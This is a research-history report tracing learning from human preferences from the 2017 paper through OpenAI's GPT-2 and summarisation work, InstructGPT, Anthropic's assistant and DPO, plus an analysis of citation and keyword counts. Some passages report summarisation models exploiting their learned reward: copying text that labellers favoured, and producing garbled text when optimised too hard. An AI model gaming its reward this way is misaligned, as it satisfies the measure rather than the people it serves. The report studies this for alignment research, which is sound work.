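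The complaint about novelty was reasonable as a judgement of the algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues had themselves written that the basic approach was not new. But it undervalued the engineering. Before 2017 nobody had shown that a few hours of cheap labour could train a deep reinforcement learning agent, and without that result there was little reason to try the method on anything larger.

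### The first papers to cite it

Some of the earliest citations came from the 2017 paper's own co-authors. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cited the paper and set out a research agenda for aligning agents with people by learning rewards. Its six authors included Leike, Martic and Legg from the original team. In the same year, Borja Ibarz and five colleagues, including Leike, Legg and Amodei, returned to Atari and combined human preferences with demonstrations. Since half of each follow-up's authors had worked on the original, these citations are good evidence that the safety teams were continuing their programme, but not that anyone else had joined it.

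By 2020, safety researchers outside the two companies could be expected to know the method. An online forum post about OpenAI's summarisation project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, introduces the 2017 paper's set-up with the phrase "As a reminder".

Other citing papers are harder to sort. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) examined whether agents pick up information about the preferences of people in their environment without being trained to. It concluded that they do, and that extracting this information could reduce the data needed to predict what people want. The stated hope was that the result would help agents perform better for humans. That could be a safety aim or a plan for a better product, and the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which.

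*PEBBLE* (2021) is a clearer example of work outside the safety programme, because its techniques don't depend on a view about misaligned AI. Its full title promises "feedback-efficient interactive reinforcement learning", and it aimed to reduce the number of questions a person had to answer, which was the main practical drawback of the 2017 method. The agent first explores without any feedback, so that the earliest clips show a wider range of behaviour. Later, whenever the reward model changes, the program recalculates the rewards for the agent's past experience so that they stay up to date.

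A small line of research grew up around this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) cites the 2017 paper and *PEBBLE*, along with *B-Pref* (a benchmark for the field) and *SURF* (another attempt to use less feedback). Several of these papers have "preference-based reinforcement learning" in their titles, so the academic researchers who adopted the deep-learning version often kept the older name.

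### Was it niche before 2022?

The safety field itself was small. In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released a bibliographic database of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) to help donors assess safety organisations. The developer of *AI Safety Papers*, a search site for the database, wrote that it was mainly for a small community. The database is a poor guide to how widely known the 2017 paper was, because a high rank would only mean that the paper was famous compared with other safety papers. The database's citation counts were totals without dates, so they can't show when interest grew.

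One reader who cared about alignment at first skipped the paper by Christiano and colleagues, because relying on people to train a system seemed like a step backwards from systems that teach themselves. The reader changed their mind only after reading more about how to specify goals, and in an undated online reading-group note called the paper a big deal but easy to underestimate. One person's account is weak evidence, but it gives a plausible reason why reinforcement learning researchers might have been slow to take an interest.

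Rankings by citations give a higher estimate of the paper's standing. In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a service that tracks research papers, ranked the paper by Christiano and colleagues fifteenth among the NIPS papers of 2017. The ranking uses citations in research papers and granted patents, according to its *Certificate of Recognition* (2026). The paper probably ranked lower before ChatGPT gave researchers many new reasons to cite it. It may well have missed Paper Digest's *Most Influential NIPS Papers* (May 2021), which listed only 15 papers from each conference. This is an inference from a single late ranking, and other papers from 2017 also gained citations after ChatGPT's release. NIPS accepted hundreds of papers in 2017, so a place some way below fifteenth would still have been high.

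"Niche" fairly describes how the method was used up to 2021, when the published work was mostly about games, simulated robots and a few language projects at OpenAI. The word is misleading for the paper itself, which a leading conference had accepted and whose method researchers outside the safety teams were already trying to improve. "Specialist" would be more accurate for both. A handful of citing papers cannot show how many of the rest came from safety researchers, and neither the reading-group note nor the 2026 ranking measures how much attention the paper received before 2022. Citation counts for each year from 2017 to 2021 would be much better evidence.

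## How did the method reach language models, from 2019 to InstructGPT?

In September 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied the 2017 method, previously used on games and simulated robots, to written English. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on people's choices between pieces of text. Three of the eight authors, Tom Brown, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, had also co-written the 2017 paper.

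Other researchers had already used human judgements to train language systems. Ziegler and colleagues cited earlier work on translation and dialogue, and followed Jaques and colleagues in penalising drift from the starting model. They also noted that Böhm and colleagues were training a summariser on human evaluations at the same time. Ziegler's group wanted to explore learning from human feedback more generally, on several tasks and with more computing power.

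### Models that learned to copy

The easier tasks were about style. GPT-2 read an excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or parts of words). Labellers hired through the company Scale AI saw four continuations and picked the most positive and happy one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. Choosing among four options instead of two provided more information from each reading of the excerpt.

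This took very little data. After training on 5,000 choices, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive feeling and 86% of the time when it was description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model using the score from a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases, which supports the argument for using human feedback. When a model was trained on the classifier's score without a penalty for drifting from the original model, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

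Training the model to summarize took 60,000 choices by human labellers. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. A program that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit and 60% on news.

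Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers" because they chose what to copy. The summaries began with the first three words of the Reddit post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

The model learned to copy because labellers rewarded it, which was not what the researchers wanted. One explanation for the labellers' preference is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries of Reddit posts and 30 of news articles, and found 26 and 29 accurate. A version first trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, and only 11 and 20 of its summaries were accurate. However, accuracy doesn't explain why labellers rejected the human-written summaries. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from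 human preferences* (2019), reports that the researchers themselves found those summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that labellers wanted to work fast, and copied sentences are quick to check.

A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model was trained to produce the lowest-rated text while still writing natural English. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

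Ziegler and colleagues gave two reasons for the work, one about capabilities and one about safety. They expected human feedback to correct mistakes that training on examples alone would miss. They were also preparing for safety proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems. These proposals are meant for work that people can't easily judge unaided, and they require people and machines to communicate in ordinary language. In the announcement, the team said it wanted to move safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which it thought was key to extracting information about human values.

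### Better summaries, and too much optimisation

Six of the 2019 paper's eight authors worked on summaries again in 2020, in the project used earlier as the worked example. Christiano led the team, and Amodei was the only other member who had been an author in 2017. The six had blamed the poor 2019 summaries mainly on the quality of the data, because they had collected it while the model was training and had little time to check the labellers' work.

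Stiennon and colleagues therefore put much more effort into working with the labellers. They hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry. They trained the contractors, answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls and regularly checked how often the contractors agreed with the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons.

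This time the trained models wrote real summaries. In 61% of comparisons, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback also wrote good summaries of news articles, although all of that feedback was on Reddit posts.

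Part of the gain came from length. Labellers tended to like longer summaries, and the models learned to write the longest ones allowed. The announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reported that correcting for this reduced the preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter model from 70% to 65%. The researchers also warned that Reddit users' summaries were not the best that people could write. Because of the cost, they did not test what the same money would have achieved if spent on excellent examples to imitate. The experiment therefore shows only that human feedback beats imitating Reddit users.

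The team also measured what happens when a model is optimized too heavily for the learned reward. They trained a series of models with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the predicted reward kept rising, but the summaries improved only up to a point and then got worse. For example, when a 28-year-old Reddit user asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, an over-optimized model produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

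As in *Pong* in 2017, the reward model was unreliable on unfamiliar behaviour, but here the researchers could vary how strongly they optimised against it and see quality rise and then fall. This is probably the paper's most useful result for safety, because it shows that a reward model can be reliable under some optimisation and become unreliable under more.

In the announcement, the researchers called the project part of their safety work and wrote that they wanted to scale human feedback to tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output. In the short term, they wanted to test whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks".

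### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The next project began with a product, OpenAI's API, which let customers' software send text to the company's GPT-3 language models and receive text back. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on a web page, but customers wanted it to follow their instructions. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper who had since moved to OpenAI. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting how a random web page would continue.

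For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. They chose people who did well on a test of handling sensitive prompts and spotting harmful answers. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on a test page called the Playground. To train the very first version, labellers had to write prompts themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and they tested the models on prompts from customers whose text they had not used in training. They built three datasets:

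| Use in training | Number of prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | Customers and labellers | A good answer, written by hand |
| Reward model | 33,000 | Customers and labellers | A ranking of several answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | Customers only | Nothing |

In supervised fine-tuning, GPT-3 practised imitating the labellers' own answers. This gave the later stages a model that already tried to follow instructions.

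For the reward model, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking gives a comparison for every pair, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Each answer therefore appears in several comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model soon memorised its training data and did worse on new answers. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one ranking together. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the largest GPT-3, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

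The last stage was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm used in the summarisation project, and included a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The reward model scored each answer, so this stage needed prompts but no new human judgements.

### What the labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the desired behaviour.

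The comparison could easily have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the test prompts for it and some of the judges had helped to train it. Ouyang and colleagues checked for both problems and found that the results changed little on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and that labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But the labellers were not the customers who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted.

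Most of these comparisons combine the effects of two kinds of human data, because InstructGPT learned from the labellers' written answers as well as their rankings. A comparison with the model that had only imitated the written answers shows what the reward model and reinforcement learning added. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, so the extra stages helped. The supervised model was also much better than GPT-3, so part of InstructGPT's success came from imitating the written answers.

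Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. The researchers' main explanation was that public datasets favour tasks with answers that a program can check. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

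RLHF explains only part of this result, because the supervised model also beat the FLAN and T0 versions without any reinforcement learning. Much of the advantage came from training on the kind of prompts that customers sent. A company with a product had access to those prompts, unlike most academic researchers.

### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT's clearest gain in truthfulness was on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a document. On these tasks, it made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

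Ouyang and colleagues were inconsistent about how much InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the introduction, they wrote that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they called the improvement "small but significant". They also thanked two of the test's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated the gains, so the larger claim may be left over from an earlier draft. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on the test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

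InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request, the two were about equal. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. It was no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

These results follow from how the researchers set up the training. They told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, since this was "what we really care about". They did not address when a model should refuse a request, leaving that to later work. In their view, perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

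InstructGPT also made simpler mistakes. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that no scientific evidence supported them. The researchers thought it accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained one. It sometimes hedged too much on simple questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately, and only later mentioned that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

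### The alignment tax

Training on human feedback lowered the models' scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common-sense passage completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, meaning the performance developers give up to make a model behave as people want. They worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

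Their remedy was to mix the original training task back in. During reinforcement learning, the model also practised predicting the next word in ordinary text of the kind GPT-3 had learned from. Training then maximised

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_start) + γ × average log π(x)

where x is a passage of ordinary text and γ sets how much the extra practice counts. If the model becomes worse at predicting ordinary text, the last term falls, so training pushes it to keep its old skills. At γ = 0, this is the usual RLHF objective. The researchers called the mixed version PPO-ptx, and it is the version they normally mean by "InstructGPT".

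Mixing reduced the declines in score on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, on a later version of SQuAD and in translation. Labellers liked the mixed version about as much as the unmixed one. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

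The method also needed little computation. Fine-tuning the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion calculations per second.) These figures leave out labellers' wages and failed experiments, but Ouyang and colleagues reported that the data and all the training runs still cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, which could be a reason to use the method even for a company with no interest in safety.

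### From supervising stronger systems to serving users

OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and made them the default on its API, where they had been in beta for more than a year. OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

The stated purpose had shifted by then. In 2019, the researchers wanted to learn about human values and prepare for debate and similar schemes. In 2020, they gave both safety and useful tasks as reasons for the work. Ouyang and colleagues described the aim in the abstract of their 2022 paper as aligning language models with "user intent on a wide range of tasks". They noted that, in practice, the models learned the preferences of about 40 labellers, who followed OpenAI's instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. A customer might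 want a model that keeps people on a website as long as possible, which those people may not want.

Ouyang and colleagues still connected RLHF to its original safety purpose. They presented InstructGPT as part of the same research programme as the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers, and wrote that RLHF was a building block in several proposals for aligning superhuman systems. They defended work on current models because it shows quickly what works and what doesn't, but admitted that its main drawback is that it doesn't directly address the problems that arise only with systems more capable than people. Their own procedure avoided some of those problems, since labellers generally had instructions to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. The 2019 and 2020 papers had treated supervision beyond people's own ability as the eventual goal.

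Usefulness had been one of the aims since 2017, so it would be wrong to say that safety research turned into product research. The experiments had changed in which aim they tested. Ouyang and colleagues noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, and distinguished their own work by its purpose of advancing alignment. That is a fair distinction about motives, but it would be hard to see from the training alone.

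Christiano is the only author of the 2017 paper who also co-wrote all three OpenAI papers. By the time the third appeared, he had left for the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. Leike led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe. Ouyang and colleagues cited the 2017 paper as a source of their technique, as the technique's origin in games and simple robots, and as part of their programme for aligning AI with human intentions. A reader who wanted to train a better chatbot could use the technique without taking up that programme.

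### A second laboratory

Anthropic, an AI company where Amodei and Brown now worked, published its own version of the method in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. They skipped the stage in which the model learns to imitate written answers, and they updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week with new comparisons. Amanda Askell co-wrote both this paper and the InstructGPT paper.

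Bai and colleagues also trained for harmlessness, which Ouyang and colleagues had put off. Some workers asked the model for help and picked the better of two answers. Others tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour, such as helping with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful answer. The two aims conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both sets of comparisons could learn to favour helpful answers to ordinary requests and polite refusals of harmful ones.

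Bai and colleagues found that small models did worse on tests after RLHF, a loss known as an alignment tax. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF on tests without worked examples and about as well on tests with them. RLHF also made models that had already been trained on code better at programming. The researchers concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without fine-tuning it for alignment, since aligned models were likely to be easier to use as well. That argument would appeal even to developers who weren't worried about long-term risk.

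In early 2022, developers could also build such an assistant without RLHF. Bai and colleagues described LaMDA, a large dialogue model by Thoppilan and colleagues, as learning from people's ratings through supervised methods rather than reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, however, RLHF soon became routine. *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, used it to train the helpful models from which its experiments started, and cited the April paper for the procedure.

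## How fast did citations grow, and how far can the counts be trusted?

By the end of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were both training assistants with human feedback. Over the next three years, the number of papers using the method's vocabulary rose from a few dozen a year to well over a thousand. Citations of the main papers also rose, but the increase is harder to measure. Three websites list totals of 3,099, 4,260 and 19,484 citations for the InstructGPT paper.

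### Citation totals for six papers

Five of the six papers worth following have already appeared in this report: the 2017 paper, OpenAI's language papers of 2019, 2020 and 2022, and Anthropic's paper of April 2022. In the sixth, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues argued that RLHF is complex and often unstable, because researchers must first fit a reward model and then run reinforcement learning against it. Their simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

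Their shortcut starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For any reward function, one can work out exactly which policy maximises this objective. Rearranging the result gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π_start(y)) + C

Here y is a response and C depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so C cancels for two responses to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made response A ten times as probable as it was and response B a tenth as probable. Leaving out C, their rewards are 0.23 and −0.23, so the formula gives a 0.61 chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the language model until these predictions fit the labellers' choices, much as RLHF fits a reward model.

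DPO pursues the same objective as RLHF with the same kind of data, but strictly speaking it involves no reinforcement learning. The size of the RLHF literature after 2023 therefore depends partly on whether one includes DPO.

| Paper | First posted | Citations | Date of total | Rank in its NeurIPS year, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 2017 | — | — | 15 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | September 2019 | 365 | Undated | Preprint only |
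| Stiennon and colleagues | September 2020 | 373 | Undated | — |
| Ouyang and colleagues | March 2022 | 3,099 | Undated | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, second site | March 2022 | 4,260 | Undated | 1 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, third site | March 2022 | 19,484 | Undated | 1 |
| Bai and colleagues | April 2022 | — | — | Preprint only |
| Rafailov and colleagues | May 2023 | — | — | 2 |

A dash means the figure is missing, not zero. The totals of 365, 373 and 3,099 come from Awesome LLM Papers, a reading-list site. The second site identifies papers by their number in OpenAlex, a free index of research, and the third does not name its database. None of the three sites breaks down its totals by year, so they don't show when the citations were made.

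Comparisons within one site are safer than comparisons between sites, because a site's errors probably affect its entries in similar ways. On Awesome LLM Papers, InstructGPT has more than eight times as many citations as either the 2019 or the 2020 paper, even though it appeared 18 months after the 2020 paper.

The citation gap is weak evidence of who devised the technique, since Stiennon and colleagues had used much the same procedure in 2020. Many more researchers wanted a model that follows instructions than one that summarises Reddit posts, so citations depended more on how many people could use a result than on who published it first.

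### Why one paper has several totals

The largest citation total for InstructGPT is more than four times the second largest and more than six times the smallest. Several kinds of error could contribute to these gaps.

Machine learning researchers usually post a preprint before publishing at a conference. If a citation database fails to match the two versions, it keeps a separate record for each and splits the citations according to which version each citing paper lists. For example, if 7,000 papers cite the preprint and 3,000 cite the conference paper, someone who finds only the conference record will think the work has 3,000 citations instead of 10,000.

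Databases can easily count versions of the same paper on human feedback as separate papers. Stiennon and colleagues called their preprint "Learning to summarize from human feedback", but the title in the conference proceedings has "with" in place of "from". They also revised the preprint twice, the second time in February 2022, more than a year after the conference. A program that requires titles to match exactly would treat the preprint and the conference version as different papers. *Direct Preference Optimization* has a workshop version, a preprint and a conference version, so a database that doesn't merge them could give it three records.

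Records of the InstructGPT paper, by Ouyang and colleagues, differ on the number of authors and the venue. The arXiv page for the preprint, which appeared on 4 March 2022, lists 20 authors, while the site showing 4,260 citations lists ten. The site showing 19,484 citations gives the venue as NeurIPS at the top of its entry, but the reference it offers for copying calls the paper an arXiv preprint. One bibliography shows its own entry beside OpenAlex's and flags that the venues differ.

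Missing author names don't remove citations from a record, but they suggest that a program assembled it from incomplete information, and such records are harder to merge. The evidence that the citations are split between two records is still circumstantial. If the site's count of 4,260 covers only one of two records, the other should have about 15,200 citations, assuming the largest total is right.

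A database that includes citations from preprints and theses will have higher citation counts than one that covers only journals and conference proceedings. The difference is probably large for RLHF, because much of the work on it first appeared as preprints and some never appeared anywhere else.

A website may also copy a total once and never update it. If 19,484 is roughly right, InstructGPT has gained more than 4,000 citations a year on average, so a total copied a year or two ago would be far too low. None of the three sites dates its total for InstructGPT, so any of them could be out of date.

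All these errors make a count too low. A count can also be too high, for instance when a database fails to merge two versions of a citing paper and counts its citation twice. But this would rarely more than double a total, and the gap here is more than fourfold. The largest figure is therefore probably the closest to the truth, although nobody can check it without the name of its database.

### Ranking a paper against its own year

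One way to avoid the disagreement over totals is to compare a paper only with others from the same conference and year. These papers have all been available for about the same time, to the same growing number of authors who could cite them. Ranking them with a single service also applies one counting method to every paper, although the service can still miss more citations for some papers than for others.

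In Paper Digest's March 2026 rankings, the paper by Ouyang and colleagues ranks first among the NeurIPS papers of 2022, and the one by Rafailov and colleagues ranks second among those of 2023. The 2017 paper ranks fifteenth in its year. According to Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, NeurIPS accepted 679 main-track papers in 2017, 2,687 in 2022 and 3,218 in 2023, so fifteenth place in 2017 is roughly the top 2%. That year's papers also included *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

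These ranks support the view that InstructGPT and DPO became central to the field, and that the 2017 paper became prominent without being among the few most-cited papers of its year. They do not show how far apart the citation counts are, so the first paper in a year might have ten times as many citations as the second or only a few more.

### What fame adds to a count

A highly ranked paper can stay highly ranked because authors often cite the papers that everyone else cites. Citations made by Asta, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), provide some evidence of how much this matters. Asta answers a question by searching for relevant papers and writing a report that cites them. In *Making AI citations count with Asta*, Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025) examined nearly five million of these citations, from 113,292 queries over more than seven months.

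InstructGPT was the fifth most-cited paper in Asta's reports, with 384 citations. The GPT-3 paper came first with 919, followed by the transformer paper, a paper on prompting models to reason step by step, and the paper on BERT, an earlier language model. Most of Asta's users were AI researchers, so the list partly reflects what they asked about. Even so, it shows that InstructGPT's prominence isn't entirely due to authors copying one another's reference lists.

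Atmakuri and colleagues then compared Asta's citations with those in human-written papers published over the same months of 2025. The 1% of papers that the human-written papers cited most received 23.2% of their citations, while the 1% that Asta cited most received only 10.4% of its citations. They suggested that Asta may find relevant work that is less famous, or that human authors may routinely cite a few foundational papers whatever their topic. If the second explanation is right, a good part of a famous paper's citation count comes from habit.

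The researchers' first comparison gave figures of 30.6% and 9.2%, which made the difference look much larger. It included only papers that both sources had cited, and human authors had made far more citations than Asta. Many of these papers had only one citation from Asta, which made Asta's citations look more evenly spread than they were. The researchers corrected this by drawing random samples of the human citations, each equal in number to Asta's. They also limited the corrected comparison to papers whose full text Asta could search. Without that limit, the figures are 18.7% and 11.7%. Human authors still concentrate their citations more on famous papers, but the size of the difference depends on choices of method that the headline figures don't show.

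### Papers that use the method's vocabulary

A keyword count measures how many new papers mention a subject each year, and it doesn't require matching citations to the right records. An independent project on the history of AI safety counted arXiv preprints whose titles or abstracts mention RLHF, reward models, DPO, preference optimisation or similar terms. It searched only relevant subject categories and sorted the papers by submission date. A separate search for phrases specific to AI safety counted each matching paper once.

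| Year | RLHF and related terms | Change on previous year | AI safety phrases | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | | 351 | |
| 2022 | 43 | × 1.7 | 427 | × 1.2 |
| 2023 | 275 | × 6.4 | 890 | × 2.1 |
| 2024 | 1,010 | × 3.7 | 2,191 | × 2.5 |
| 2025 | 1,777 | × 1.8 | 3,813 | × 1.7 |

Over the four years, the first count grew 71-fold and the second about 11-fold. The searches use different phrases, and a paper can match one, both or neither, so dividing 1,777 by 3,813 does not give the share of safety papers that were about RLHF. For example, a paper that uses DPO to improve a model's arithmetic would match the first search but probably not the second.

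The biggest proportional jump came in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. In 2022, when the InstructGPT preprint appeared, the count rose by only 18 papers, although researchers had ten months that year to respond to it. This suggests that ChatGPT attracted more researchers than the paper describing its method. The evidence isn't conclusive, because projects prompted by the preprint might easily have taken until 2023 to finish. Monthly counts would help separate the two effects.

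Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, gives a more technical explanation for the rise in 2024. He says in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open-source tools when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that people took until about the autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then, in his words, "opened the floodgates of post-training research", which studies what developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. If Lambert is right, much of the growth in 2024 came from a substitute that needs less compute than the method OpenAI had used.

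The count rose by 232 papers in 2023, 735 in 2024 and 767 in 2025. Percentage growth had slowed by 2025, but the number of papers added each year had not fallen. These yearly increases give a better idea of when most of the work appeared than the early growth factors, which look dramatic because the starting count was small.

### Why the early counts are too low

The starting figure of 25 is probably too low, because much of the early work used older names for the method and a keyword search would miss it.

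A search for the modern terms could easily miss two of the founding papers. In the abstract of the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote about human preferences between "trajectory segments" and used neither "RLHF" nor "reward model". Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues wrote in theirs of "building a model of reward by asking humans questions", which describes a reward model but would not match a search for that exact phrase. The search would find the two later OpenAI papers that built on these, because Stiennon and colleagues used "reward model" in their abstract and Ouyang and colleagues wrote out "reinforcement learning from human feedback" in full.

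If the search missed half of the relevant papers in 2021, the true number was 50, and growth to 2025 was about 36-fold instead of 71-fold. For RLHF to have grown no faster than the safety phrases, the search would have to have missed about 139 of 164 relevant papers in 2021, or more than five in six. Because the method had so many names, the search could well have missed dozens of papers, but missing 139 seems less likely. The safety search probably missed early papers for the same reason, so this comparison slightly understates how much faster RLHF grew.

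The later counts have the opposite fault. The search terms "DPO" and "direct preference optimisation" could match almost nothing relevant before May 2023, so the search covers a wider family of methods in 2025 than in 2021. "Reward model" now also describes systems that score the steps of a mathematical proof without human comparisons. Some authors mention RLHF in an abstract only to say they are using something else. The person who compiled the figures advised readers to trust the shape of such curves more than the exact numbers. True growth was probably well below 71-fold, but the sudden rise in 2023 is too large for changes in vocabulary to explain easily.

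### How much of the rise belonged to the field

AI research also grew quickly overall, so a topic can collect more papers and citations every year without taking up a larger share of the field. The best figures on this come from Khanbayov and Kurban, who collected 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. They used a program to extract keywords from the titles, added authors' own keywords where available, and merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model".

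The five conferences accepted 7,875 papers in 2021 and 19,800 in 2025, about 2.5 times as many. A work cited by 1% of these papers every year would get 79 citations from them in 2021 and 198 in 2025, even though its share of citing papers stayed the same. Every raw count of RLHF papers or citations includes some of this growth. But the keyword count grew by a much larger factor than 2.5, even if we assume the search missed most of the early papers.

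Language-model research is a stricter comparison because it grew much faster than the conferences did. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, that count grew by a factor of 3.9, while the RLHF keyword count grew by a factor of 6.5. If RLHF papers had only kept pace with language-model papers after 2023, there would have been about 1,080 of them in 2025, rather than the 1,777 the search found. A large part of the method's apparent rise after 2023 therefore came from the growth of language-model research.

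The jump in 2023 is harder to explain this way. RLHF papers increased 6.4 times that year, while language-model papers increased at least 2.8 times, since 340 is only an upper limit for 2022. One source also counts preprints, which appear as soon as their authors post them, while the other counts conference papers, which must first pass review and may appear many months later. Some language-model papers written in 2023 are therefore in the conference figures for 2024, which makes the growth in language-model papers in 2023 look smaller than it was.

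Reinforcement learning grew much more steadily, so general enthusiasm for it can't account for the rise of RLHF. The conferences accepted about 138 papers on reinforcement learning in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase. The total number of papers grew 8.1-fold over the same period, so reinforcement learning's share rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

Khanbayov and Kurban noticed that the number of reinforcement learning papers grew faster in 2024 and 2025, and suggested that RLHF and related methods had produced a secondary wave of interest in the field. They did not test this, and the growth could also reflect the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which became common in those years.

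These figures also depend on which labels are counted. The 1,202 papers include subtopics such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, and only about 595 have the label "reinforcement learning" itself. Similarly, about 1,296 papers in 2025 have the label "large language models", roughly a third of the 3,720 with "language model" somewhere in their keywords. Comparing a broad count for one topic with a narrow count for another could make almost any method appear to have outgrown its field.

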